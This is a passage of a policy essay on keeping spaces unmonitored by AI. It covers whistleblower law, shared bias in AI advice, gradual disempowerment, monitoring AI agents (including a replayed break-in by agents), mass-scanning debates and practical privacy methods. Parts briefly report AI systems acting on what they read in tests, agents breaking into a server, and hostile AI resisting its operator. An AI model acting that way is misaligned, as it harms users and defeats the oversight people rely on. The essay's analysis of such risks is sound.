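SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrow. A state panel recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, but lawmakers narrowed the bill while bargaining with industry in its final weeks, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be in the class with the heaviest duties, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), though newer models have probably made that count out of date.

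SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) prefer Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill, introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same text to the annual defence bill, with protection for contractors too. That addition was still a proposal in August 2026.

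| What an AI company employee in California reports, and to whom | Protection against dismissal |
|---|---|
| A broken law, to the government or inside the company | Yes, under older state law |
| A catastrophic risk, to the government or inside the company | Yes, for the employees SB 53 covers |
| A smaller but serious danger that breaks no law | Generally none, though Grassley's bill would add it |
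| Anything, to an outside safety group or the press | Generally none |

Only the last row bears on the OpenAI firings. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. Such groups can be useful because they have the expertise to judge a warning and no product to ship, but employees could use them as an excuse for leaking trade secrets.

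Companies can silence people with money as effectively as with the threat of dismissal. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Laws against retaliation apply at the last step of the monitoring chain, when the employer acts on what it has learned. They leave the employer free to find out who complained, and the employee then has to prove why the dismissal happened. An anonymous channel works one step earlier, by making it harder to identify who complained, but it fails if only a few people could have known what the report contains.

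### Judgement formed with AI's help

People's opinion of an AI system is a useful check only if it does not come from the system. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 20 percent chance of noticing a fault. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If all ten ask the same AI model and accept its answer, their combined chance is only the model's chance of catching the fault, which may be 20 percent.

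Asking a different company's model may not restore that independence. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what company to start. AI appeared in 75 percent of the models' top-five lists and usually came first when it did. No one knows how often AI should appear, so the researchers also asked the models to estimate salaries, which they could compare with official records. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by 10 percent, while the real difference between matched jobs was under 3 percent. All 11 models overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for other jobs.

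That is a shared error about AI, though it concerns jobs and not whether an AI system is safe. Trabelsi and colleagues also tested the models without users, who might have ignored the advice.

The argument is more about influence than observation. Ten people unobserved in a sealed room are not independent if they all consult the same offline model, but they would be if they argued on live television without consulting AI. Observation adds to influence when a company records what persuades each user and adjusts its product to match. Tech Policy Press' *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* makes this link to privacy directly, blaming surveillance-based business models for turning tools that help people think into tools that persuade them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025) also argues that prediction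 is most profitable when a company can control what people do next. Both articles warn about incentives, but neither measures how much anyone's opinion of AI has changed.

People may also need what *Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026) calls a "back stage", where they can change their minds about AI. Someone who has confided in an AI companion for a year might find it easier to admit doubts about it to a friend on a walk, with no AI listening.

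### Organising against a provider

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over society without any AI system trying to take it from them. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting. The second is that they depend on people. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

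If AI does most of the work, people earn and spend less, and strikes become less effective. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please voters, as in some oil states now. Companies and countries that hold back on AI lose out to those that don't, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop. Using one system to fix another can also backfire. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them.

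Monitoring plays a smaller part in this account. Like the writers on lock-in, Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might stop unrest before it starts. A company could do something similar on a smaller scale. For example, the residents of a city might book doctors, claim benefits and message their neighbours through one company's assistant. If they planned a boycott in those messages, the company could learn the date and offer the organisers a discount the day before.

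An unmonitored meeting place would help the residents coordinate, but it would not give them bargaining power. Warehouse workers whom robots have replaced can plan a strike in secret, but the company will lose nothing when they strike. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, private organising is most valuable while companies and governments still need people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for all assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, because people who are losing their jobs might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to respond in time.

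Some of the people with the most leverage have so far organised in public. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined open campaigns to influence AI policy. These employees are hard to replace, at least for now, but customers who depend on a single provider may be more cautious about organising openly.

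### Which arguments need a hostile AI

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes several ways AI could disempower people, including a group of humans using it to seize power. None of the four arguments depends on AI seeking power.

| Argument | What is enough to make it apply | What a hostile AI would add | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers need to talk in private | An operator that can read their drafts, or a model trained on their tests | Much more danger | Anthropic's email experiment |
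| Employees need to report safely | An employer that wants to avoid bad news | Warnings that never arrive | The firings and leak-tracing at OpenAI |
| Judgement needs independence from AI | Errors that many models share | Deliberate persuasion | Trabelsi and colleagues' tests |
| Customers need to organise | A provider protecting its income | Resistance even to its own operator | Employers' monitoring of workers |

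The argument about employees is the strongest because it relies on ordinary commercial motives and tools companies already have. The argument about overseers becomes urgent only if AI systems act on what they read, which they have done mostly in tests.

Keeping AI out of a discussion also means losing its help. AI can find a contradiction that tired reviewers would miss in 4,000 pages of test results. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that voters may prefer legislators who draft bills with trustworthy AI tools they alone control over legislators who rely on lobbyists. In a 2024 Google DeepMind experiment, members of discussion groups preferred an AI mediator's summary of their common ground to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The groups were discussing British public policy, however, so the result may not apply to discussions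 about whether to switch off the AI itself.

Overseers would probably do better with a trustworthy AI taking part in the review than without one, but they can't assume the system under review is trustworthy, since that is what they are trying to find out. They could instead use a different model on their own computers, with no connection to the system or its maker. That model might still share the reviewed system's blind spots, so it would make sense for overseers to write down their own views before consulting it.

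The case for keeping some places unobserved by AI is mostly conceptual. No one has shown that an AI system escaped correction because it could observe the people trying to correct it. Researchers could plant faults in a model and randomly assign review teams to work without AI, with a separate AI, or with the faulty model reading their discussion, then count the faults each team finds. Companies could compare how many safety concerns employees raise before and after they introduce AI that searches messages. If teams found as many faults in all three conditions and employees raised as many concerns as before, the case for excluding AI would be much weaker.

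### Monitoring the AI without exposing its users

AI systems need monitoring too, and a record of what an assistant did also shows what someone asked it to do. OpenAI said in October 2026 that when it replayed the events of the Hugging Face break-in, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The replay may overstate how well the monitors work, because the company already knew what had happened, but 30 hours would have been enough time to stop the agents. Kulveit and colleagues also want more measurement, including of how deep people's relationships with AI become, which would be hard to study without asking about private conversations or looking at them.

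More recording does not always catch more faults. Let a be the chance that monitoring reveals a fault and r the chance that a person reports it. If the two are independent,

chance of catching the fault = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − r)

Suppose that recording only an AI system's actions reveals 40 percent of its faults, and that people independently report half of all faults. Together they catch 70 percent. If the company also records every conversation, monitoring might reveal 50 percent. But if people become afraid to speak and report only 20 percent, the total falls to 60 percent. In this example, recording everything catches more faults only if people still report more than 40 percent of them.

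The conflict is mildest in a company's own tests, where there are no customers to expose. The Hugging Face break-in started in such a test, so OpenAI could have recorded everything its agents did without reading any customer's messages. Once a system is in public use, the operator can record actions instead of conversations. For a travel assistant, the operator would record the websites it opened and the money it spent, but not why the customer was flying to a clinic abroad. Such records would show an assistant breaking into a server, but not lying to its user.

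Reviewers who need to read a flagged passage could see it without the user's name, which a separate office would hold and release only under published conditions. Removing names is weak protection by itself, as the deanonymization tests showed, so reviewers should also see as little text as possible and delete it soon. A company can forbid managers to use safety logs to trace complaints, but employees will believe the rule only if someone outside the company can check that it is followed. Some private computing methods let a monitor read data and release only an alert.

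Developers can also train assistants to disclose less. An August 2026 post in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "AI"* (2026) reproduces a summary of research that used about 700 artificial examples to train models to judge what information is appropriate to share in a given situation. The training greatly reduced inappropriate disclosures without making the models worse at their tasks. It limits what an assistant shares with others, but not what its operator records.

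*I want the deal that the US government got* quotes Anthropic as saying that it has no access to the prompts that the US Department of War gives Claude, and contrasts this with how companies weigh ordinary users' privacy against safety. A regulator or a union could use the same arrangement to discuss an AI company in private. But the arrangement also prevents Anthropic from seeing whether the department is misusing the model or the model is misbehaving, so the department has to notice both by itself.

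## The security case for monitoring, and searches that reveal only threats

A back room where twenty workers can plan a strike unobserved is just as useful to twenty people planning an attack. Anyone who wants to preserve unmonitored spaces has to address the harm people do in them, from beatings at home to attacks that could one day kill millions.

### Harm behind closed doors

The home is the best protected unmonitored space, and many women and children are in more danger there than anywhere else. United Nations agencies estimated that partners or relatives killed about 50,000 women and girls in 2024, some 60 percent of all women and girls intentionally killed that year. Often the only witnesses to earlier assaults are the victim and perhaps the children. A recording could settle whose account is true, and software that recognised a beating could call the police while it was happening.

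But the abuser often controls the household's devices, and a man who runs the family's cameras can use them to check who visits his wife. The police officers who looked up ex-girlfriends in licence-plate records had similar access to monitoring data. Monitoring at home would help victims only if someone other than the abuser controlled it.

Child abusers rely on privacy to commit abuse and to trade images of it. ACT's *Policymakers can protect children without breaking the internet* (2026), from a trade group for app developers, reports that 2025 was the worst year on record for the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such images. The IWF's count of AI-generated abuse videos rose from 13 the year before to about 3,400, an increase of 26,395 percent. Police depend heavily on technology companies to report this material. When the EU's legal permission for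 companies to scan messages was about to lapse in March 2026, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

Surveillance has also stopped terrorists. In 2006 British investigators hid a camera and a microphone in a London flat and watched two men they already suspected build bombs, disguised as soft drinks, to take onto transatlantic airliners. The evidence for watching everyone, rather than just suspects, is much weaker. In 2014 an American government watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reviewed the National Security Agency's collection of nearly all Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome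 of an investigation.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most far-reaching argument for watching everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

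Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have rediscovered it, and they could not have confiscated all the glass.

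The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

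- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have the usual wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Censoring dangerous knowledge only delays its rediscovery. Restricting materials fails if the materials are everywhere, and threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because a handful could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The remaining option is what he calls preventive policing, which means watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it.

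The policing would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 99 percent of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed.

To show what this might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's identities until an investigator needs them. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. That price is plausible. Under Patel's assumptions for security cameras, but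 with 70 tokens per frame, $140 would pay for a model to read one frame about every 1.6 seconds all year, but it wouldn't also cover the necklace or the officers.

Bostrom also argues that waiting for the danger to appear could be a mistake. Building such a system would take years, while a blogger might explain within days how to misuse a newly published laboratory result. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. But the next government could also use it, and Bostrom accepts that this could make oppression more likely.

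He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false, and he does not say whether the surveillance would be worth its dangers. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Surveillance also risks locking in a dictatorship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that universal surveillance removed a 2 percent risk of devastation but added a 5 percent risk of permanent dictatorship. It would be worth having only if devastation were more than two and a half times as bad as the dictatorship. Harsh surveillance might also make more people want to cause such devastation.

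### Letting everyone watch

The writer David Brin answers the danger of oppression differently. He thinks mutual transparency protects people better than hiding does. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he describes two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other anyone can, and there are cameras inside the police station too. Brin prefers the second city. He thinks that a city without cameras is no longer possible, because cameras keep getting smaller and cheaper, and that secrecy laws mostly protect the powerful.

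Evidence from phone cameras partly supports Brin. In 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a "medical incident", but a teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on his neck. Schneier objected in 2008, however, that seeing the same information does not make people equal. A police officer who learns a driver's name can arrest the driver, but the driver can do very little with the officer's name. If the warehouse workers and their managers could all watch one another's meetings, the workers could no longer surprise the managers with a walkout, but the managers could still dismiss them. Mutual transparency works best for catching officials who break rules that somebody else will enforce.

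The essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* agrees with Brin that much of this knowledge is coming anyway. It expects governments to adopt mass surveillance for their most urgent purposes, such as stopping terrorists, and then to use it for others. Society can respond to newly visible facts in three ways. It can accept them, as many countries have largely done with homosexuality. It can purge the people concerned, which is ugly if a school expels its gay pupils but attractive if a subway bans its most antisocial riders. Or it can pretend not to know, as anti-discrimination laws require of employers who can easily see an applicant's race.

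The essay favours accepting harmless behaviour. It recommends using surveillance to catch officials who misuse surveillance, and rewriting laws to match how people really behave, since a speed limit that everyone exceeds by 20 miles an hour would become unbearable if cameras enforced it every time. This is sensible advice, but it could fail if automated enforcement arrives before the laws change. Cameras can be trained to enforce a law in a year or two, while some American states kept their sodomy laws for decades after most people had stopped wanting arrests.

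### How a search can reveal only threats

Nobody has to ignore private information that a search never reveals. A police officer who opens a suitcase to look for a bomb also sees the owner's medicines and letters, while a trained dog reacts only to the explosives. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that AI could make searches that used to need human judgement similarly selective, so that the police would learn less about innocent people than they do now. American airports have already made such a change. Their body scanners used to show an officer a detailed picture of each passenger's body under the clothes. By mid-2013, software was marking suspicious spots on a generic outline instead.

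Selective inspection is automated search designed to reveal only matches to a defined threat and nothing about anyone else. An old FBI case shows how it could work. In 2010 agents looking for two bank robbers in the American West obtained records of the phones that had been near four of the banks. The records contained about 150,000 numbers, nearly all of them belonging to people who had nothing to do with the robberies. Computer scientists later designed a way to find the overlap between such lists without showing anyone the rest. A selective version of the search would go like this:

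1. *Define the target.* A judge approves a precise rule, such as "phones that were near at least three of the four banks when the robbers struck".
2. *Search automatically.* Software compares the phone companies' lists while they are still encrypted, so no agent reads them.
3. *Reveal only matches.* The police receive the few numbers that fit the rule.
4. *Discard the rest.* The software deletes its working copies, so nobody can search them later for something else.
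5. *Audit the searcher.* An outside body checks that the software applied the approved rule, and publishes how many searches the police ran and how many matches they got.

The wider idea is structured transparency, which Andrew Trask and colleagues, including Garfinkel, set out in a 2020 paper. They want information to be usable for one agreed purpose without becoming available for others, and they break the problem into five parts. The searcher should not see the raw data. The answer should not reveal more than intended. Everyone should be able to check that the data is genuine and that the software ran the calculation it was supposed to. Finally, someone has to control who may change the rules. Mathematics can help a great deal with the first four parts, but the fifth is mostly a political problem.

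A narrow search can still do harm if it targets the wrong people. The same software could compare phones near three union meetings and give an employer only the names of the organisers, and the employer could then fire them.

Precise rules also suit some crimes better than others. A computer can check whether someone was near three robbed banks, but software that has to judge whether a conversation is part of a plot will sometimes be wrong.

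### Screening 100 million people

Suppose a government screens the messages of 100 million people, of whom 1,000 are plotting an attack. The software detects 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so just under 1 percent of the people it flags are plotters. As with deanonymization, precision falls sharply when the people sought are rare.

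A second AI could review everyone the first one flagged. If it also detects 99 percent of plotters and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the innocent, about 980 plotters and 1,000 innocent people would remain flagged, so nearly half would be plotters. These figures assume that the two systems make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely. Both could wrongly flag a novelist's notes for a thriller, or a teenager's messages about a shooting game, for the same reason. The table shows what happens if the second system automatically repeats some of the first one's false positives.

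| Stage | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Second review, independent mistakes | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |
| Second review, repeats a tenth of the false positives | 980 | 10,900 | 8% |
| Second review, repeats half of them | 980 | 50,500 | 2% |

If a detective needs 40 hours to look into each person, 40 detectives could check the 1,980 people in the second row within a year. Checking everyone in the last row in the same time would take more than a thousand detectives.

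The result also depends on how common plotters are. If there were only 10, even two independent stages would leave about 100 innocent people flagged for every plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might support jailing people at that ratio, but only after attacks had destroyed a few great cities. In ordinary times, a flag should lead to a closer look and never directly to punishment.

It would also be hard to know whether the 99 percent detection rate was accurate. A government can test false positives on millions of harmless messages, but it has few real plots to test detection on, and plotters who know about the software will change how they write. Even at 99 percent, the two stages together miss about 20 of the 1,000. That would be an extraordinary success against ordinary terrorism, but a catastrophe if each plotter could destroy a city. Screening of this quality would therefore fail in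 the case Bostrom uses to justify it.

### Scanning messages on phones

The closest real example of such screening is the search for child abuse material in private messages. To find images the authorities already know about, software converts each picture into a short fingerprint, which stays almost the same if someone resizes the picture, and compares it with a list of fingerprints from child-protection groups. New images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them, can't be matched against a list, so a classifier has to estimate whether an image or message is abusive.

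ECLAG, a coalition of children's charities, and DOT Europe, a lobby group for internet companies, say that online services have used such tools for more than a decade and that the tools preserve privacy (ECLAG and DOT Europe, 2026). A company can run them on its own servers if it can read the messages. With end-to-end encryption it can't, so the scan has to happen on the phone, before encryption or after decryption. Engineers call this client-side scanning.

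Apple came close to introducing it. In August 2021 the company announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its online storage. Nobody at Apple would see anything until an account had about 30 matches, and the list would include only fingerprints supplied by child-protection groups in at least two countries. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Within weeks, outsiders had extracted the fingerprinting software from Apple's devices and made pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 and later said that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

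Security researchers had made that objection from the start. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites a 2021 paper in which a group of them warned that putting a scanner on everyone's phone is much the same as intercepting everyone's messages. In September 2025, nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries signed a letter against an EU draft that would have required scanning images and links, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. *‘Danger to Democracy’*, an account of the letter by the campaigner Breyer, quotes its claims that on-device scanning undermines encryption however engineers build it, that detectors would make too many mistakes among hundreds of millions of users, and that "all known algorithms are fundamentally susceptible to evasion".

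The IWF disagrees about known images, and calls the matching technology effective and privacy-preserving. The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of search. If a service carries a billion pictures a day and the matching software wrongly flags one in a million, it produces 1,000 false alarms a day, which trained staff could check. A classifier for new images that wrongly flags one in a thousand produces a million false alarms a day. Matching known images on a company's own server is therefore the strongest case for selective inspection, since the target is narrow and nearly everyone agrees on it. Moving the same search to the phone lets criminals study the software and practise evading it.

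### The EU's scanning proposal in late 2026

EU privacy law normally stops messaging companies from scanning private messages. A temporary exception let them scan voluntarily for child abuse material, and Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo do so. The exception expired on 3 April 2026, after members of the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). In July, more members voted to reject a renewed version than to keep it, 314 to 276 (European Parliament, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). It survived because a rejection at that stage needs a majority of all members, including those who don't vote. Parliament excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states accepted this version on 23 July, with only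 Hungary against (Council of the EU, *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26*, 2026), and the exception now runs until April 2028.

The permanent law is still under negotiation. The European Commission's first draft, in May 2022, included scanning of encrypted messages on people's devices. Parliament rejected that, and so did the member states after years of argument (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). By the end of June 2026, negotiators had agreed on almost everything except detection (Tar, 2026, *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law*).

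At least nine governments want to let companies search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament would allow searches only for known images, among specific users and with a judge's permission. Its negotiators say the courts would strike down anything that allows mass surveillance. After talks on 29 September, the Irish government, which chairs the member states' side, reported that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model for private messages, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026).

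A leaked Irish proposal would delete the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Until the end of November, these messages had seemed safely outside the law. The German bar association warns that the change could allow companies to scan messages on the device. Nearly 600 scientists signed a new letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the last planned round of talks is on 8 December. If those talks fail, the temporary exception stays in force.

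### Who controls the list

The changes to the EU proposal show how easily what a search looks for can change. Over four years, the drafts have ranged from detecting grooming in encrypted chats to detecting only known images, and the leaked text suggests the scope may widen again. The software would barely need to change each time. Someone who adds a political cartoon's fingerprint to the list gets a report on everyone who shares it, and users can't tell, because a fingerprint doesn't show what picture it came from. Apple's rule about two countries was meant to prevent this, but two friendly governments could agree to add the same cartoon.

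The European Parliament has tried to write the limits of selective inspection into law. Under its March 2026 amendments, software that scans text must be unable to "deduce the substance of the content" and may only detect patterns that point to abuse (European Parliament). This describes phrase matching reasonably well but fits a modern language model badly, because a model can hardly tell grooming from an aunt's birthday message without interpreting both. Applied to such a model, the law would limit what the software reports but leave the interpreting step of the monitoring chain in place.

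Whether such a search reveals only threats therefore depends on who runs it. Outside auditors could test the software with planted examples, compare its search list with the one a judge approved, and publish the number of false alarms. Brin's mutual transparency is useful here because the searchers can be watched closely even if the people whose messages they search are not. But audits offer little protection if the government dismisses the auditors.

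People may also hold back even if no human ever reads their messages. In the screening example with two independent stages, an innocent person has about a one in 100,000 chance of remaining under suspicion. That is far below the 5 percent risk that the speaker in the earlier model would accept, so someone who believed the figure would have almost no reason to keep quiet. But people may not be easily reassured. In Kazakhstan a promise of encryption did not make people more open, and the students who thought an AI was watching them had fewer ideas than those with a human watcher. Years of published audits might persuade people that the figure is right, but a single scandal could destroy that trust.

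### Guarding materials instead of people

Governments can often stop an attack by controlling a step that involves few people. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine for it, and that laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who work with dangerous germs. Many DNA suppliers already compare orders with the genes of known pathogens. This is also selective inspection, but it covers people who order DNA, without monitoring everyone else's conversations.

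Child abuse can also be fought without scanning everyone's private messages. Investigators can infiltrate the forums where abusers trade images, and companies can remove known images from public sites. In the EU talks, Spain's representative argued for wide scanning by citing more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok. The organisations found those videos without access to anyone's encrypted chats. Such methods will miss abusers who share images only in small private groups, which is a real drawback of leaving those groups unscanned.

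Bostrom replies that controlling materials gives only partial protection, because it fails against a weapon that anyone could make from household goods. But every weapon so far that could kill millions has needed materials, equipment or skills that few people have. While that remains true, a government can reduce the danger more cheaply by watching a few hundred laboratories and suppliers than by watching eight billion people. The case for building universal surveillance in advance depends on the chance that a weapon anyone could make at home will appear with too little warning to build the surveillance afterwards, and nobody has a good way to estimate that chance.

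## Technical ways to keep a space unmonitored

People can keep their conversations unobserved without waiting for governments to decide whom to watch. Suppose twelve tenants are planning a lawful campaign against a rent increase. They meet in person every two weeks, message one another between meetings, and want to keep their plans from the landlord until they are ready. They can protect a remark by breaking any one link in the monitoring chain, and the earliest links are the safest to break.

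### Sensing: keeping microphones and cameras out

The most reliable method is to meet in a room without devices. A tenants' group, for example, can leave its phones at home, meet in a flat without a smart speaker, and unplug the router, because Wi-Fi signals can reveal movement. This works however advanced the watcher's software is. It is inconvenient, since a babysitter can't reach a parent and nobody can look up the rent rules. The phones should stay switched on at home. If twelve phones travel to the same street and are switched off at seven o'clock, the phone companies' records reveal the meeting.

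People who need a device nearby can use a hardware switch, which physically disconnects the microphone or camera so that malicious software can't turn it back on. Apple's recent laptops disconnect the microphone when someone closes the lid. A sliding cover blocks a webcam's picture but not its sound. The mute button in a video-call program is weaker because it depends on software to stop the audio. Even a good switch controls only one device, and other people in the room have to trust the owner that it is off.

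Searching a room for hidden cameras helps somewhat. A lens reflects light back towards its source, so it glints in a torch beam. Sriram Sami and colleagues reported in 2021 that software using the laser depth sensor in some phones found 89 percent of hidden cameras, while people using only their eyes found 46 percent. Neither method finds a microphone, which has no lens.

AI glasses are hard to spot because they look like ordinary glasses. 404 Media's *This App Warns You if Someone Is Wearing Smart Glasses Nearby* describes a hobbyist's app that detects the Bluetooth signals they broadcast. The app's default range is about 3 to 10 metres indoors, and it also reacts to virtual-reality headsets from the same manufacturers, according to Help Net Security's *Android app uses Bluetooth signals to detect nearby smart glasses*. Worse, Meta's second-generation Ray-Bans stop broadcasting once they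 connect to the wearer's phone, as Virtual Reality News reports. The app therefore misses them in normal use, so a lack of warning doesn't mean that no one nearby is wearing them.

Jamming interferes with the recording itself. In 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago built a bracelet that emits ultrasound. People can't hear it, but a microphone's circuits turn it into noise that covers speech. The bracelet works only at short range, may disturb hearing aids, and might fail against software that cleans up noisy speech. Infrared lights can dazzle a camera, but people have to carry them in case someone films them. Fortune (2026) reports that some people joke about singing Disney songs near smart glasses, presumably so that copyright filters will block the video.

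### One person's device exposes everyone

All these methods run into the bystander problem: one person's device records everyone present, including people who never agreed to it. If each of n people has a chance p of bringing something that records, and they decide independently, then

chance that nobody records = (1 − p)ⁿ

One tenant who brings a recorder into a room can leave it monitored, however careful the others are. If each of twelve tenants independently has a 10 percent chance of bringing one, the room is free of recorders only 28 percent of the time. If the chance is 2 percent, that rises to 78 percent.

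Makers of camera glasses rely on a small recording light to warn bystanders. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a diary study in which 15 wearers said that glare, distance and crowds could hide the light, and that people unfamiliar with it might not know what it meant. The study did not measure how often bystanders miss the light.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of the glasses in China and 293 potential bystanders. Bystanders wanted more control over sharing, and more say before recording began, than wearers were willing to give. In sensitive settings, 65 to 90 percent of bystanders said they would take defensive action.

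Wang and colleagues asked twenty researchers and experienced users to assess twelve possible protections, and all of them involved trade-offs. A badge that tells cameras to stop requires effort from bystanders, and manufacturers can ignore it. Automatic face blurring requires none, but bystanders can't tell whether it is on, so it doesn't reassure them. Wang and colleagues recommend automatic protection in the most sensitive places, which would need manufacturers' cooperation. A small group can avoid relying on manufacturers by agreeing to leave smart glasses, watches and phones outside.

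### Storing and interpreting: encrypted messages and the assistant on the phone

Between meetings, the tenants can use end-to-end encryption, so that the messaging company can't read what they write. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2024) explains that outsiders shouldn't be able to learn anything about the content, not even whether it contains a particular word. This protects the tenants against hackers and curious employees at the messaging company, and against a court order to that company for their messages. It takes almost no effort, because WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal encrypt messages this way by default. The protection fails if the app has a serious bug or someone has put spyware on a phone.

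Encryption doesn't keep out an assistant that reads messages on the phone. If the model runs on a server, the phone has to send the readable text there. Knodel and colleagues compare this to a friend who decodes a secret letter and shows it to other people, except that a phone can do it automatically.

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted that the company's Copilot assistant could do a user's Christmas shopping by listening in on family group chats. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, replied that an assistant with that much access would be "a kind of a backdoor" into Signal, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. In The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026), she adds that an attacker who hijacks such an agent can read what it has collected without breaking any encryption.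 Copilot would also be reading messages from the user's relatives, who never agreed to that.

How much an assistant sees depends on its settings. The digital-rights group EFF examined phones' AI features and found that Google could see any WhatsApp message a user wrote through its Gemini assistant. Google kept these messages by default, and for 72 hours even if the user had turned off the activity history. WhatsApp messages dictated to Siri also passed through Apple's servers. Incoming messages were safer, because Gemini could read them only if the user gave it access to notifications, and Apple summarized notifications on the phone itself.

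Phone and app makers have started to add controls. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* says that Gemini can enter only the apps a user allows, and that there will be a log of which assistants used which apps in the past 24 hours. In 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots of its chats on Windows, because Microsoft's Recall feature regularly saves pictures of the screen. Signal warned that the block could interfere with screen readers, which blind people rely on.

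Deleting messages by default limits what a watcher can find later. With disappearing messages, every phone in the chat erases each message after a set time, so a thief who unlocks one in June can't read messages from April. But a tenants' group that uses this setting also loses its own record of who promised to book the hall. The method fails if someone takes a screenshot or an assistant has saved a summary. An employer may also treat the setting as suspicious, as OpenAI reportedly did.

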